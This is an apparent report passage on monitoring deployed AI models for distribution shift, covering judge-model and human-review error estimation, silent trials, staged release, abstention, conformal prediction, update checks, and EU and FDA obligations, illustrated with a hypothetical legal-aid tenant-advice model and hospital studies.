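The reviewed cases must be chosen at random. Suppose the lawyers save time by reviewing only answers that the judge flagged, and find that 88% of them are wrong. The average difference between their verdicts and the judge's is then −12 percentage points, and the formula gives an impossible error rate of about −9%. Less obvious selection is more dangerous because the result looks plausible. If reviewers skip long case files and the judge misses more errors in those files, the estimate will be too low, and no one will be able to tell from the numbers.

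The human-reviewed cases must also come from the same period as the other cases, and the same version of the judge must grade both. Suppose the office measures the 1.6-point correction in January and keeps using it. In June, the judge's provider updates the model, and the new version flags only 1% of answers. The office would estimate an error rate of 2.6% even if the true rate was still 4.6%. Running the new judge on January's reviewed cases would correct for the update, but not for new kinds of question on which the judge does worse.

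Changing a few examples in a judge's prompt can change how often it accepts answers. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a judge that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos, after a few worked examples in its prompt. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge's acceptance rate rose to 29.5 percentage points above the human consensus on one set of questions and 19.5 points above it on another. When most were rejections, the judge still tracked the human consensus. Using equal numbers of both removed the inflation, though the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. An office that adds a few examples of good answers to its judge's prompt could therefore make its model seem to improve when the model hasn't changed.

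A judge can also miss errors that it shares with the adviser. If both models learned the old 30-day notice period, the judge will accept every answer that repeats it. Human review of randomly chosen cases would still reveal these errors if the reviewers know about the new law.

A recent hospital study shows how much the measured error rate depends on the sample that people review. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki, Capone and colleagues about a tool in Epic's record software that summarizes patients' notes. They evaluated 706 summaries from a health system with seven hospitals. An automated detector split 671 of the summaries into 40,452 statements and flagged 11.8% of the statements as hallucinations.

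Doctors had checked the detector on only five other summaries, which contained 295 statements, and it agreed with them on 97%. The 3% disagreement is large compared with the 11.8% rate, which would fall to about 8.7% if every disagreement was a false alarm and rise to about 14.8% if every one was a missed hallucination. The true uncertainty is greater, because statements from the same summary tend to be right or wrong together, and five summaries can't represent seven hospitals.

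The summaries also drew on an average of 5.8% of each patient's available notes. Many hospital notes repeat earlier ones, so this doesn't prove that the summaries left out important facts. But a detector that checks only the statements in a summary can't find what is missing, so reviewers should look for omissions separately. When the tool generated 385 summaries twice, only 37.9% of the pairs had the same meaning, so reviewers should also expect different errors if someone runs it again.

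Some monitoring methods apply the same correction repeatedly over time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a judge's labels with a few true ones to calculate a lower limit on the model's running error rate. The method raises an alarm when this limit exceeds the highest plausible original rate by more than a chosen tolerance. If the original rate was at most 3% and the tolerance is 1 percentage point, an alarm means that the running rate is almost certainly above 4%. Unlike the repeated daily tests in the previous section, this method lets the office check after every batch without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm. It reacts to errors rather than to changed wording, so it could detect a change in the law that input monitors miss. But it needs a steady supply of correct human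 labels.

### Errors that reviewers miss

All these calculations treat the reviewers' verdicts as correct, yet reviewers overlook errors too. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, describes a randomized trial at a pediatric emergency department. Doctors either put together discharge documents from templates or edited drafts by a language model. They edited 48 of the 58 model drafts, but some kinds of error were much harder to catch than others:

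| Error in the model's draft | Corrected by doctors | Left in the final document |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 18 of 22 (82%) | 4 |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 6 of 22 (27%) | 16 |

A doctor who has just seen the patient may notice a statement with no basis in the record but may skim past a wrongly expanded abbreviation, because it looks like ordinary medical language. Raters found no seriously consequential discrepancies in the final documents. But with only 58 model-assisted documents, the true rate of such discrepancies could still be as high as 5%, at 95% confidence.

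The number of edits is therefore a poor measure of quality. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* reports a pilot with 100 hospital admissions in which junior doctors changed a smaller share of the text in AI-generated summaries than in physician-written ones. Senior doctors then found more inaccuracies in the AI-generated summaries. Tracking only edits would have made the AI-generated summaries look better.

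To estimate how many errors its reviewers miss, the legal-aid office can have two lawyers check the same answers separately. Suppose the first finds 20 errors in 500 answers, the second finds 15, and 12 are on both lists. The second lawyer caught 12 of the first lawyer's 20 errors, or 60%. If the second lawyer catches 60% of all errors, there are 15/0.6 = 25 errors in total. Together the lawyers found 23, so they probably missed about two.

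This assumes that each lawyer is equally likely to catch every error. If some errors are hard for everyone, like the abbreviations in the trial, both lawyers will miss the same ones and the estimate will be too low. The office can test for this by planting errors, such as a wrong deadline or a repealed rule, in copies of old answers and counting how many of each kind the lawyers find.

### Why outcomes can mislead

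If tenants who follow the model's advice keep their homes, that is some evidence that the advice was good, but outcomes have three weaknesses as a measure of error.

Case outcomes arrive late. If eviction cases take six months and the model's advice gets worse in January, most of the evidence won't appear until July. Early results can also be unrepresentative, because cases that tenants don't contest finish fastest.

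Outcomes also exist only for some decisions. Suppose 100 tenants learn that the model rated their claims against a landlord as weak. Ninety give up, ten sue anyway, and three of those ten win. The office will never learn how many of the other 90 would have won. It can't assume 30%, because tenants who sue despite the rating may have better evidence than those who give up. Lawyers would have to review a random sample of the 90 to find out whether the model's ratings are discouraging people with good claims.

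The advice can also change the outcome used to judge it. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to deteriorate, and 40 of them would do so without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent 20 of the 40 from getting worse. The records show that 20 of the flagged patients deteriorated, so the model's flags seem to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If the doctors become faster and prevent 30 cases, the figure falls to 10%, even though the model is no less accurate.

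A prediction's effect on treatment can also hide errors. If a model wrongly predicts that a patient will die and doctors stop treatment as a result, the patient's death makes the prediction look correct. Retraining the model on such records would reinforce the mistake.

A bad outcome can be a good reason to review a case. If a tenant asks the model about a deadline and later loses by default, a lawyer should read the model's answer. The lawyer should judge it by the facts available when the tenant asked, since good advice can still lead to a bad result.

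### Silent trials

In a silent trial, a system runs on live cases, but the people handling them don't see its output, so its advice can't change the outcomes. The cases are also as recent and messy as those the system will face after launch.

The legal-aid office could run a six-week trial. Software would send each new question to the model and store its answer, while caseworkers answered as usual. Lawyers would then review a random sample of both sets of answers without knowing which came from the model. They could add cases in which the model and the caseworker disagreed, but reviewing only those would miss cases in which both gave the same wrong answer, for example because both relied on an old leaflet.

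A Dutch academic hospital made a similar comparison before it put a summary tool into routine use. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, reviewers compared 292 pairs of summaries, one by a doctor and one by the tool. They found no significant difference in correctness or total score, but both reviewers trusted 95.5% of the doctors' summaries and only 85.3% of the tool's. A small number of bad failures can leave average scores similar, so the hospital would need to know what was wrong with the summaries that reviewers did not trust.

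An organization must decide in advance what to do if a silent system appears to detect an emergency. For example, the model might flag a deadline tomorrow that a tenant's caseworker has overlooked. The office could have a lawyer who is not handling the case read urgent alerts and step in if necessary. It should record each intervention, because that case no longer shows what would have happened without the model.

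Silent trials can't show how people will use the advice, so they would not have revealed the problems in the Oxford trial. They also can't test a chatbot's follow-up questions, because no user is there to answer them.

### Staged release

An organization has to let some people use the system to learn how they respond to it. It can start with a small group and expand if reviewers find an acceptable error rate in that group's cases.

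The Brussels hospital still changes its assistant in stages. Staff first test a new model on medical exam questions and the hospital's own standard tasks. A group of doctors then tries it in real clinical work for a fixed period, and the hospital uses their feedback to decide whether to release it to everyone or reject it. The hospital also records which version produced each answer, so staff can trace an error to a particular update.

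Volunteers may not be typical users. Griot and colleagues suspect the doctors in their pilot gave more feedback partly because they were enthusiasts who knew researchers were studying them. Enthusiasts might also write better questions or check answers more carefully. The office could instead choose at random which caseworkers get the model first, and compare their reviewed cases with those of colleagues still waiting for it.

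UCLA's *Epic Generative Artificial Intelligence Chart Summarization Tool* describes a 90-day randomized trial of this kind before a wider release. The trial's main measure is doctors' self-reported workload. An organization that copies the design should also have reviewers count errors in both groups, since a tool can save doctors effort while making their notes less accurate.

A small first stage can reveal common problems but easily misses rare ones. If one answer in a thousand contains a dangerous error, there is a 44% chance that a pilot with 815 answers, like the one in Brussels, will contain none. Even a reviewer who caught every error in those answers could not rule out that risk, so reviews have to continue as more people start to use the system.

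## Choosing a response once shift is found

Suppose the legal-aid office's reviewers find that serious errors have risen from 2% of answers to 6%. The best response depends on the cause, which the office can often identify by changing one thing at a time. It could re-ask 40 questions that the model got wrong, with the current statute in the input. If that corrects 22 answers, the office could rerun the other 18 with a few worked examples of local practice, which might correct another 9. It should also rerun all 40 with nothing changed, because a model's answers vary and some errors will disappear by chance.

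| Likely cause | Evidence the office needs | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The model's facts are out of date | It gives superseded answers, but gives current ones when it receives the current document | Update the documents |
| The model doesn't follow local conventions | Its facts are current, and local examples correct its errors | Add examples to the prompt, or fine-tune if there are several hundred reviewed cases |
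| The training text covers some kinds of case thinly | Errors cluster in kinds of case that staff can describe, and reviews show few errors elsewhere | Narrow the permitted use |
| Users leave out facts | Accuracy recovers when staff supply the missing fact | Require the fact in a form |
| The share of cases with each answer has changed | The model gives its answers in new proportions, but reviewed cases of each type look the same as before | Recalibrate the model's confidence and reset any alarm levels |
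| Unknown, and the harm is serious | Reviewers confirm dangerous errors but find no pattern | Withdraw the system |

If an error could cause someone to lose their home, the office should first stop the model from answering the affected questions, then look for the cause. Otherwise, the office can start with the responses that are easiest to reverse. For example, staff can replace a statute in the search index in an hour and restore the old version if the answers get worse.

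A change in the share of cases with each answer is easy to overlook because each case looks normal. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) simulated such changes for small language models that choose from a list of options. Monitors based on confidence or embeddings detected at most 1% of the changes. A test that compared how often the models gave each answer with the usual counts detected 95% to 99%, but it also raised a false alarm in 6% to 10% of the simulations without a change.

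### Fine-tuning, narrowing and withdrawal

Fine-tuning suits conventions that affect many cases and are hard to write down, such as the way one hospital's staff describe patients. Lang1, for example, beat much larger general models at predicting hospital outcomes only after fine-tuning on local records. Fine-tuning is a poor way to add a fact that may soon change again, because each change would require another round of training.

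Updating a model may also take more labelled cases than an office has. Saeed and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 0.6 billion parameters to sort bank customers' messages into 77 types. Fine-tuning on 75 labelled messages brought no clear benefit. With 150, accuracy rose from 18% to 40%, and with 300 it reached 47%, which is still too low for most uses.

Narrowing the permitted use works when errors are concentrated in certain kinds of questions. Suppose the model is wrong on 30% of rent board questions, which make up a tenth of the total, and on 5% of the rest. Its overall error rate is 7.5%. Sending every rent board question to a caseworker would cut the error rate on the questions the model still answers to 5%. If the software recognizes only 80% of rent board questions, that rate would be about 5.5%. The office should therefore test how well the software recognizes the questions it should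 exclude.

Withdrawing the model can also harm people. Suppose the office answers 2,000 questions a month with the model, and 6% of the answers (120) contain a serious error. Without the model, staff could answer 1,200 questions with serious errors in 2% (24), and 800 tenants would get no advice. If one in ten of those 800 would then miss a deadline, withdrawal leaves 104 people badly off, slightly fewer than before. If one in five would, the number is 184. When nobody knows the cause, the error rate may keep rising, so a close result favors withdrawal. The office should decide in advance what error rate would trigger withdrawal, who may order it, and who will do the work in the meantime.

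### Abstention

A system can also remain in use but decline the cases it is most likely to get wrong. The office sets a confidence limit, and the software sends any question below it to a caseworker. Raising the limit reduces errors but leaves more work for staff. The table uses invented results for 1,000 questions with known answers:

| Lowest confidence at which the model answers | Questions answered | Errors | Error rate among answers | Questions for caseworkers |
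|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% | 0 |
| 70% | 900 | 62 | 6.9% | 100 |
| 85% | 700 | 26 | 3.7% | 300 |
| 95% | 400 | 8 | 2.0% | 600 |

Raising the limit from 70% to 85% avoids 36 of the model's errors and gives caseworkers 200 more questions, which take about 67 hours at 20 minutes each. If caseworkers are wrong on 10% of these questions, the change prevents 16 errors overall rather than 36. They should probably answer before seeing the model's suggestion, because Stanford Medicine describes studies in which clinicians followed incorrect AI advice even when they could have detected the error.

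The measured error rate also depends partly on luck. At the 85% limit, 26 errors in 700 answers are consistent with a true rate of up to 4.8%, at 90% confidence. If the office tries many limits and keeps the one with the best result, its measured error rate will tend to be below the true rate. The office should choose the limit on one set of questions and measure its error rate on another.

None of this helps if confidence stays high when the model is wrong, as it did in the invented degradation test.

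### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. It is simplest when the model chooses from a fixed list. To get sets that contain the right answer at least 90% of the time, the office could do the following:

1. Collect n questions with known answers that the model did not see in training. These are the calibration cases.
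2. Give each a score of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gave to the right answer. A high score means the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and find the one in position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up. Call it q.
4. For a new question, include every answer whose score is no higher than q.

With 99 calibration cases, q is the 90th lowest score. If q is 0.85, the set includes every answer with a probability of at least 15%. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 70% to a notice period of 30 days, 20% to 60 days, and 10% to 90 days. The set is {30 days, 60 days}, and the software could send the question to a caseworker because it has two possible answers.

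The guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. Random cases from the same distribution meet this condition. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90. When it is, the set contains the right answer. The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate or well calibrated, but a bad model produces large sets.

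Distribution shift breaks the assumption of exchangeability. In the first section's example, 90% of the developer's test cases were routine, but only half of the clinic's were. Suppose the prediction sets contain the right answer for 95% of routine cases and 45% of complex ones. On the developer's mix, they contain it in 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90% of cases, as promised. On the clinic's mix, they contain it in 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 45% = 70%.

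Tibshirani, Foygel Barber, Candès and Ramdas (2019) repaired the method for covariate shift in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*. They use the same importance weights, w(x), as the clinic did when it reweighted the developer's test, and give calibration case i a share of

w(xᵢ) / [w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x_new)],

where x_new is the new case. The limit q becomes the lowest score at which the shares of all cases at or below it add up to 90%. If they never do, the set includes every answer. In the clinic example, complex cases now carry about half of the total weight instead of a tenth, so q rises. The sets might then contain the right answer for 98% of routine cases and 82% of complex ones, which restores the 90% average. They are also larger, so more cases go to a doctor.

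Weighting assumes that the right answer to each input, p(y|x), has not changed, and that every kind of case in use could have appeared among the calibration cases. It also assumes that the weights are known. An office usually has to estimate them, for example with a classifier that separates old questions from new ones, and the guarantee is then only approximate. Weighting can't correct for concept shift, where the right answer has changed. If the model gives an outdated notice period a probability of 97%, the weighted set may contain only that answer.

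### Calibration and abstention in SHIFT-JEV

Saeed and colleagues tested several of these responses together in October 2026. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters on tasks such as sorting news articles and answering science questions. They then tested the models under nine kinds of shift, including bank messages, financial tweets, reordered options and questions where none of the options fit.

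After fine-tuning, the researchers applied temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's confidence without changing its preferred answer. It raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add to 1. With T = 2, for example, probabilities of 90% and 10% become 75% and 25%. The researchers chose T using familiar cases with known answers.

| Average under shift | 0.6B model, before | 0.6B model, after | 4B model, before | 4B model, after |
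|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.289 | 0.087 | 0.182 | 0.078 |
| Accuracy | 57.5% | 64.2% | 80.4% | 80.1% |

Both models became much better calibrated, but only the smaller one became more accurate. Better calibration did not make the smaller model useful on unfamiliar tasks. On the bank messages, its calibration error fell from 0.47 to 0.11 while its accuracy stayed near 19%. Of the most confident 5% of its answers to bank messages and financial tweets, 30% to 60% were wrong. No confidence threshold can make such a model safe for those tasks, so the remedy is to exclude those tasks or train the model on them.

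The abstention layer was meant to keep errors below 10% of the answers given. The researchers compared four rules in 27 tests (nine kinds of shift, each with three training runs):

| Rule for deciding when to answer | 0.6B: answered | 0.6B: tests above 10% errors | 4B: answered | 4B: tests above 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 43% | 15 | 56% | 5 |
| Learned uncertainty score | 38% | 5 | 56% | 3 |
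| Full SHIFT-JEV system | 33% | 4 | 60% | 6 |
| Conformal set with one answer | 54% | 14 | 74% | 9 |

The learned score is a small statistical model that predicts errors from several signs of uncertainty, including the number of options and the gap between the two most likely ones. On the smaller model, it did far better than the highest probability alone. The full system also checked for unusual inputs and odd formatting, and on the smaller model it checked whether reordering the options changed the answer. These extra checks added little. The researchers tested all three training runs on the same questions, so small differences in the counts mean little.

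Using conformal sets let the system answer the most questions, but its error rate often exceeded the target. This is partly because the conformal guarantee applies to the share of all sets that contain the right answer, not to the error rate on the questions the system answers. Suppose the guarantee is 90%, and 900 of 1,000 sets contain the right answer, but all 100 failures are among the 500 sets with a single answer. A system that answers only those 500 questions will be wrong 20% of the time.

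A system can also have a low error count because it rarely answers. With a target of 5%, the full system had no failures in any test, but it answered none of the shifted questions with the smaller model and 1.4% with the larger one. When the researchers removed the right option from the list, leaving only wrong answers, it abstained on only about 40% of questions. A legal-aid office that gives a model a fixed list of answers should include "none of these" and test whether the model uses it.

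### Would a simpler model be safer?

Some researchers argue that organizations should avoid large models where conditions change. Lukas (2026), in *Epistemic Compression*, argues that flexible models learn temporary patterns along with lasting ones, and lose more accuracy when the temporary ones disappear. Collecting more data may not help, because old data lose their value. Lukas estimates that intensive-care records stay useful for about three years, and that a hospital might collect 7,000 comparable stays a year. Only about 21,000 stays would be useful at any time, however long the hospital kept collecting.

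To test the argument, Lukas trained models on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2014 and used them to predict deaths in later years. A neural network's AUROC fell from 0.954 to 0.760 by 2017–2019, while a nine-variable logistic regression's rose slightly, from 0.733 to 0.739. Lukas counts this in the simple model's favor because it changed less. But the neural network was still more accurate in the later years, and in its worst period it scored 0.740 against the simple model's 0.716. A hospital would usually prefer the model that ranks patients better, even if its performance has declined. Overfitting may also explain part of the neural network's decline, because the 0.954 appears to come from the training records.

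On loan defaults, the simple and complex models were almost equal in their worst periods, at 0.674 and 0.671. Lukas also scored 15 fields on stability and amount of data, and the scores correctly predicted which kind of model would win in 13 of them. This is weak support, because a simple model could win in the unstable fields by declining less, and Lukas calls the comparison exploratory. One of the wins also looks misclassified, because Lukas treats Epic's sepsis model as a complex model that lost to a simple score, but Epic's original model was a penalized logistic regression.

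The main reply to Lukas is that a large language model can adapt without retraining. The models in Lukas's analyses had fixed inputs, such as age and heart rate, and no way to receive a new rule. A language model can receive the new statute or a few worked examples in its input, and models nearly always followed the current rule when Ahmed and colleagues supplied it. Lukas's comparison of 15 fields also includes only one language task, translation, and the complex model performed better on it.

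Adapting from context, however, requires someone to notice that the rule has changed and supply the new one. Zeng and colleagues found that models often left out part of a complicated revision. An old document in the input can also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A simple system can be easier to correct. If the legal-aid office keeps notice periods in a table, staff can change one number when the law changes and know which answers it affects.

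Lukas's proposed test is useful whichever side is right. An organization builds a simple model with inputs that experts choose, compares it with the complex one on cases from a later period or another site, and adopts the complex one only if it performs better by a margin set in advance. The organization can also run both. For example, the office's software could check every deadline the language model gives against the table and send any disagreement to a caseworker.

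### When an update repairs one group and harms another

Fine-tuning changes parameters that a model uses for many tasks, so training on one kind of case can make it worse at others. Changes to a prompt can do the same, as when an instruction to follow documents makes a model accept outdated ones. An overall score can hide this, as in these invented results for an update meant to improve answers about notice periods:

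| Kind of question | Questions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| State notice periods | 450 | 360 (80%) | 423 (94%) |
| County court filing | 350 | 315 (90%) | 318 (91%) |
| Rent board rulings | 100 | 80 (80%) | 65 (65%) |
| Housing discrimination | 100 | 95 (95%) | 94 (94%) |
| All | 1,000 | 850 (85%) | 900 (90%) |

To find such harm, the office should keep a fixed set of questions for each kind of case, run the old and new versions on every question, and count the answers that changed. Suppose that 20 of the rent board answers went from right to wrong and 5 went from wrong to right. If the update made no real difference, each of these 25 changes would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 20 or more going from right to wrong would be about 0.2%. The office can be fairly sure that the update made the rent board answers worse overall.

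Saeed and colleagues automated a similar check. Their software accepted an update only if it produced a statistically significant improvement in accuracy on the new kind of case, at the 10% level, and lowered accuracy on earlier kinds by no more than five percentage points. With the smaller model, the software correctly rejected every update in a stage where nothing had changed. Average accuracy across four kinds of task reached 70.5%, compared with 66% to 68% for other training methods, though most of that gain came from training techniques such as mixing old examples with new ones, rather than the check.

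With the larger model, the check rejected a useful update on financial tweets in all three runs. The update had raised accuracy by 2.5 to 7.5 points, but the test had only 80 cases, too few to confirm so small a gain. An office can also accept a harmful update if it pools the earlier kinds of case, which the update was not meant to change. In the table above, overall accuracy on those three kinds fell from 89.1% to 86.7%, well within a five-point limit, although rent board answers had become much worse. Each group that could suffer serious harm needs its own limit and enough cases to test it.

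An update also makes old confidence limits unreliable. Saeed and colleagues set new ones after training, using 160 cases for each kind of task. Even with the new limits, 11.6% of the smaller model's answers to familiar questions were wrong in one run, above the 10% target. The office should reset its limits after every update, including updates by the model's provider, and keep the previous version so it can switch back.

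### Legal duties in the EU and the United States

The EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) will require some of this monitoring. Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyze data on performance throughout a system's life. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to monitor it according to the provider's instructions. If these organizations have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. Under Article 73, providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 if someone has died.

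These duties depend on how a system is used. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage, assessing a person's creditworthiness, and helping courts interpret the law. A legal-aid office's system for advising tenants probably falls outside the list, because the office is not a court. The Act also exempts systems used only for military purposes.

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules that were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which can include medical devices. Once they apply, a substantial modification will require a new assessment. Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider described those changes in advance and the first assessment covered them.

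The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely effects. Once the FDA has reviewed the plan as part of an application to market the device, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application for each. A plan to retrain a model on each hospital's records could fit this arrangement if the manufacturer specifies the tests in advance.

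Much decision-support software is not legally a medical device. A 2016 law excludes software that meets all four conditions listed in Mondaq's *Ringing In The New Year With Digital Health* (2026): it does not analyze medical images or signals, it works with medical information such as patient records or guidelines, it supports recommendations to a health professional, and it lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January, gives the agency's current, non-binding interpretation. The agency's policy is also not to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, when a single recommendation is clinically appropriate. The FDA notes that software for patients can still count as a device.

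According to Stanford Medicine, this looser approach leaves developers and health systems with more of the responsibility for safety. A hospital that installs exempt software can't assume the FDA has reviewed how it performs or how its developer will update it.

The FDA has not decided how to regulate devices built on generative models. On 18 August 2026, it published a discussion paper (FDA, 2026) on testing them before sale and monitoring them afterwards, with comments due by 19 October. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses that the paper is neither guidance nor policy. The discussion paper raises the possibility that manufacturers will need to monitor the underlying general-purpose model as well as their own product, since another company may change that model. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to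 prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.
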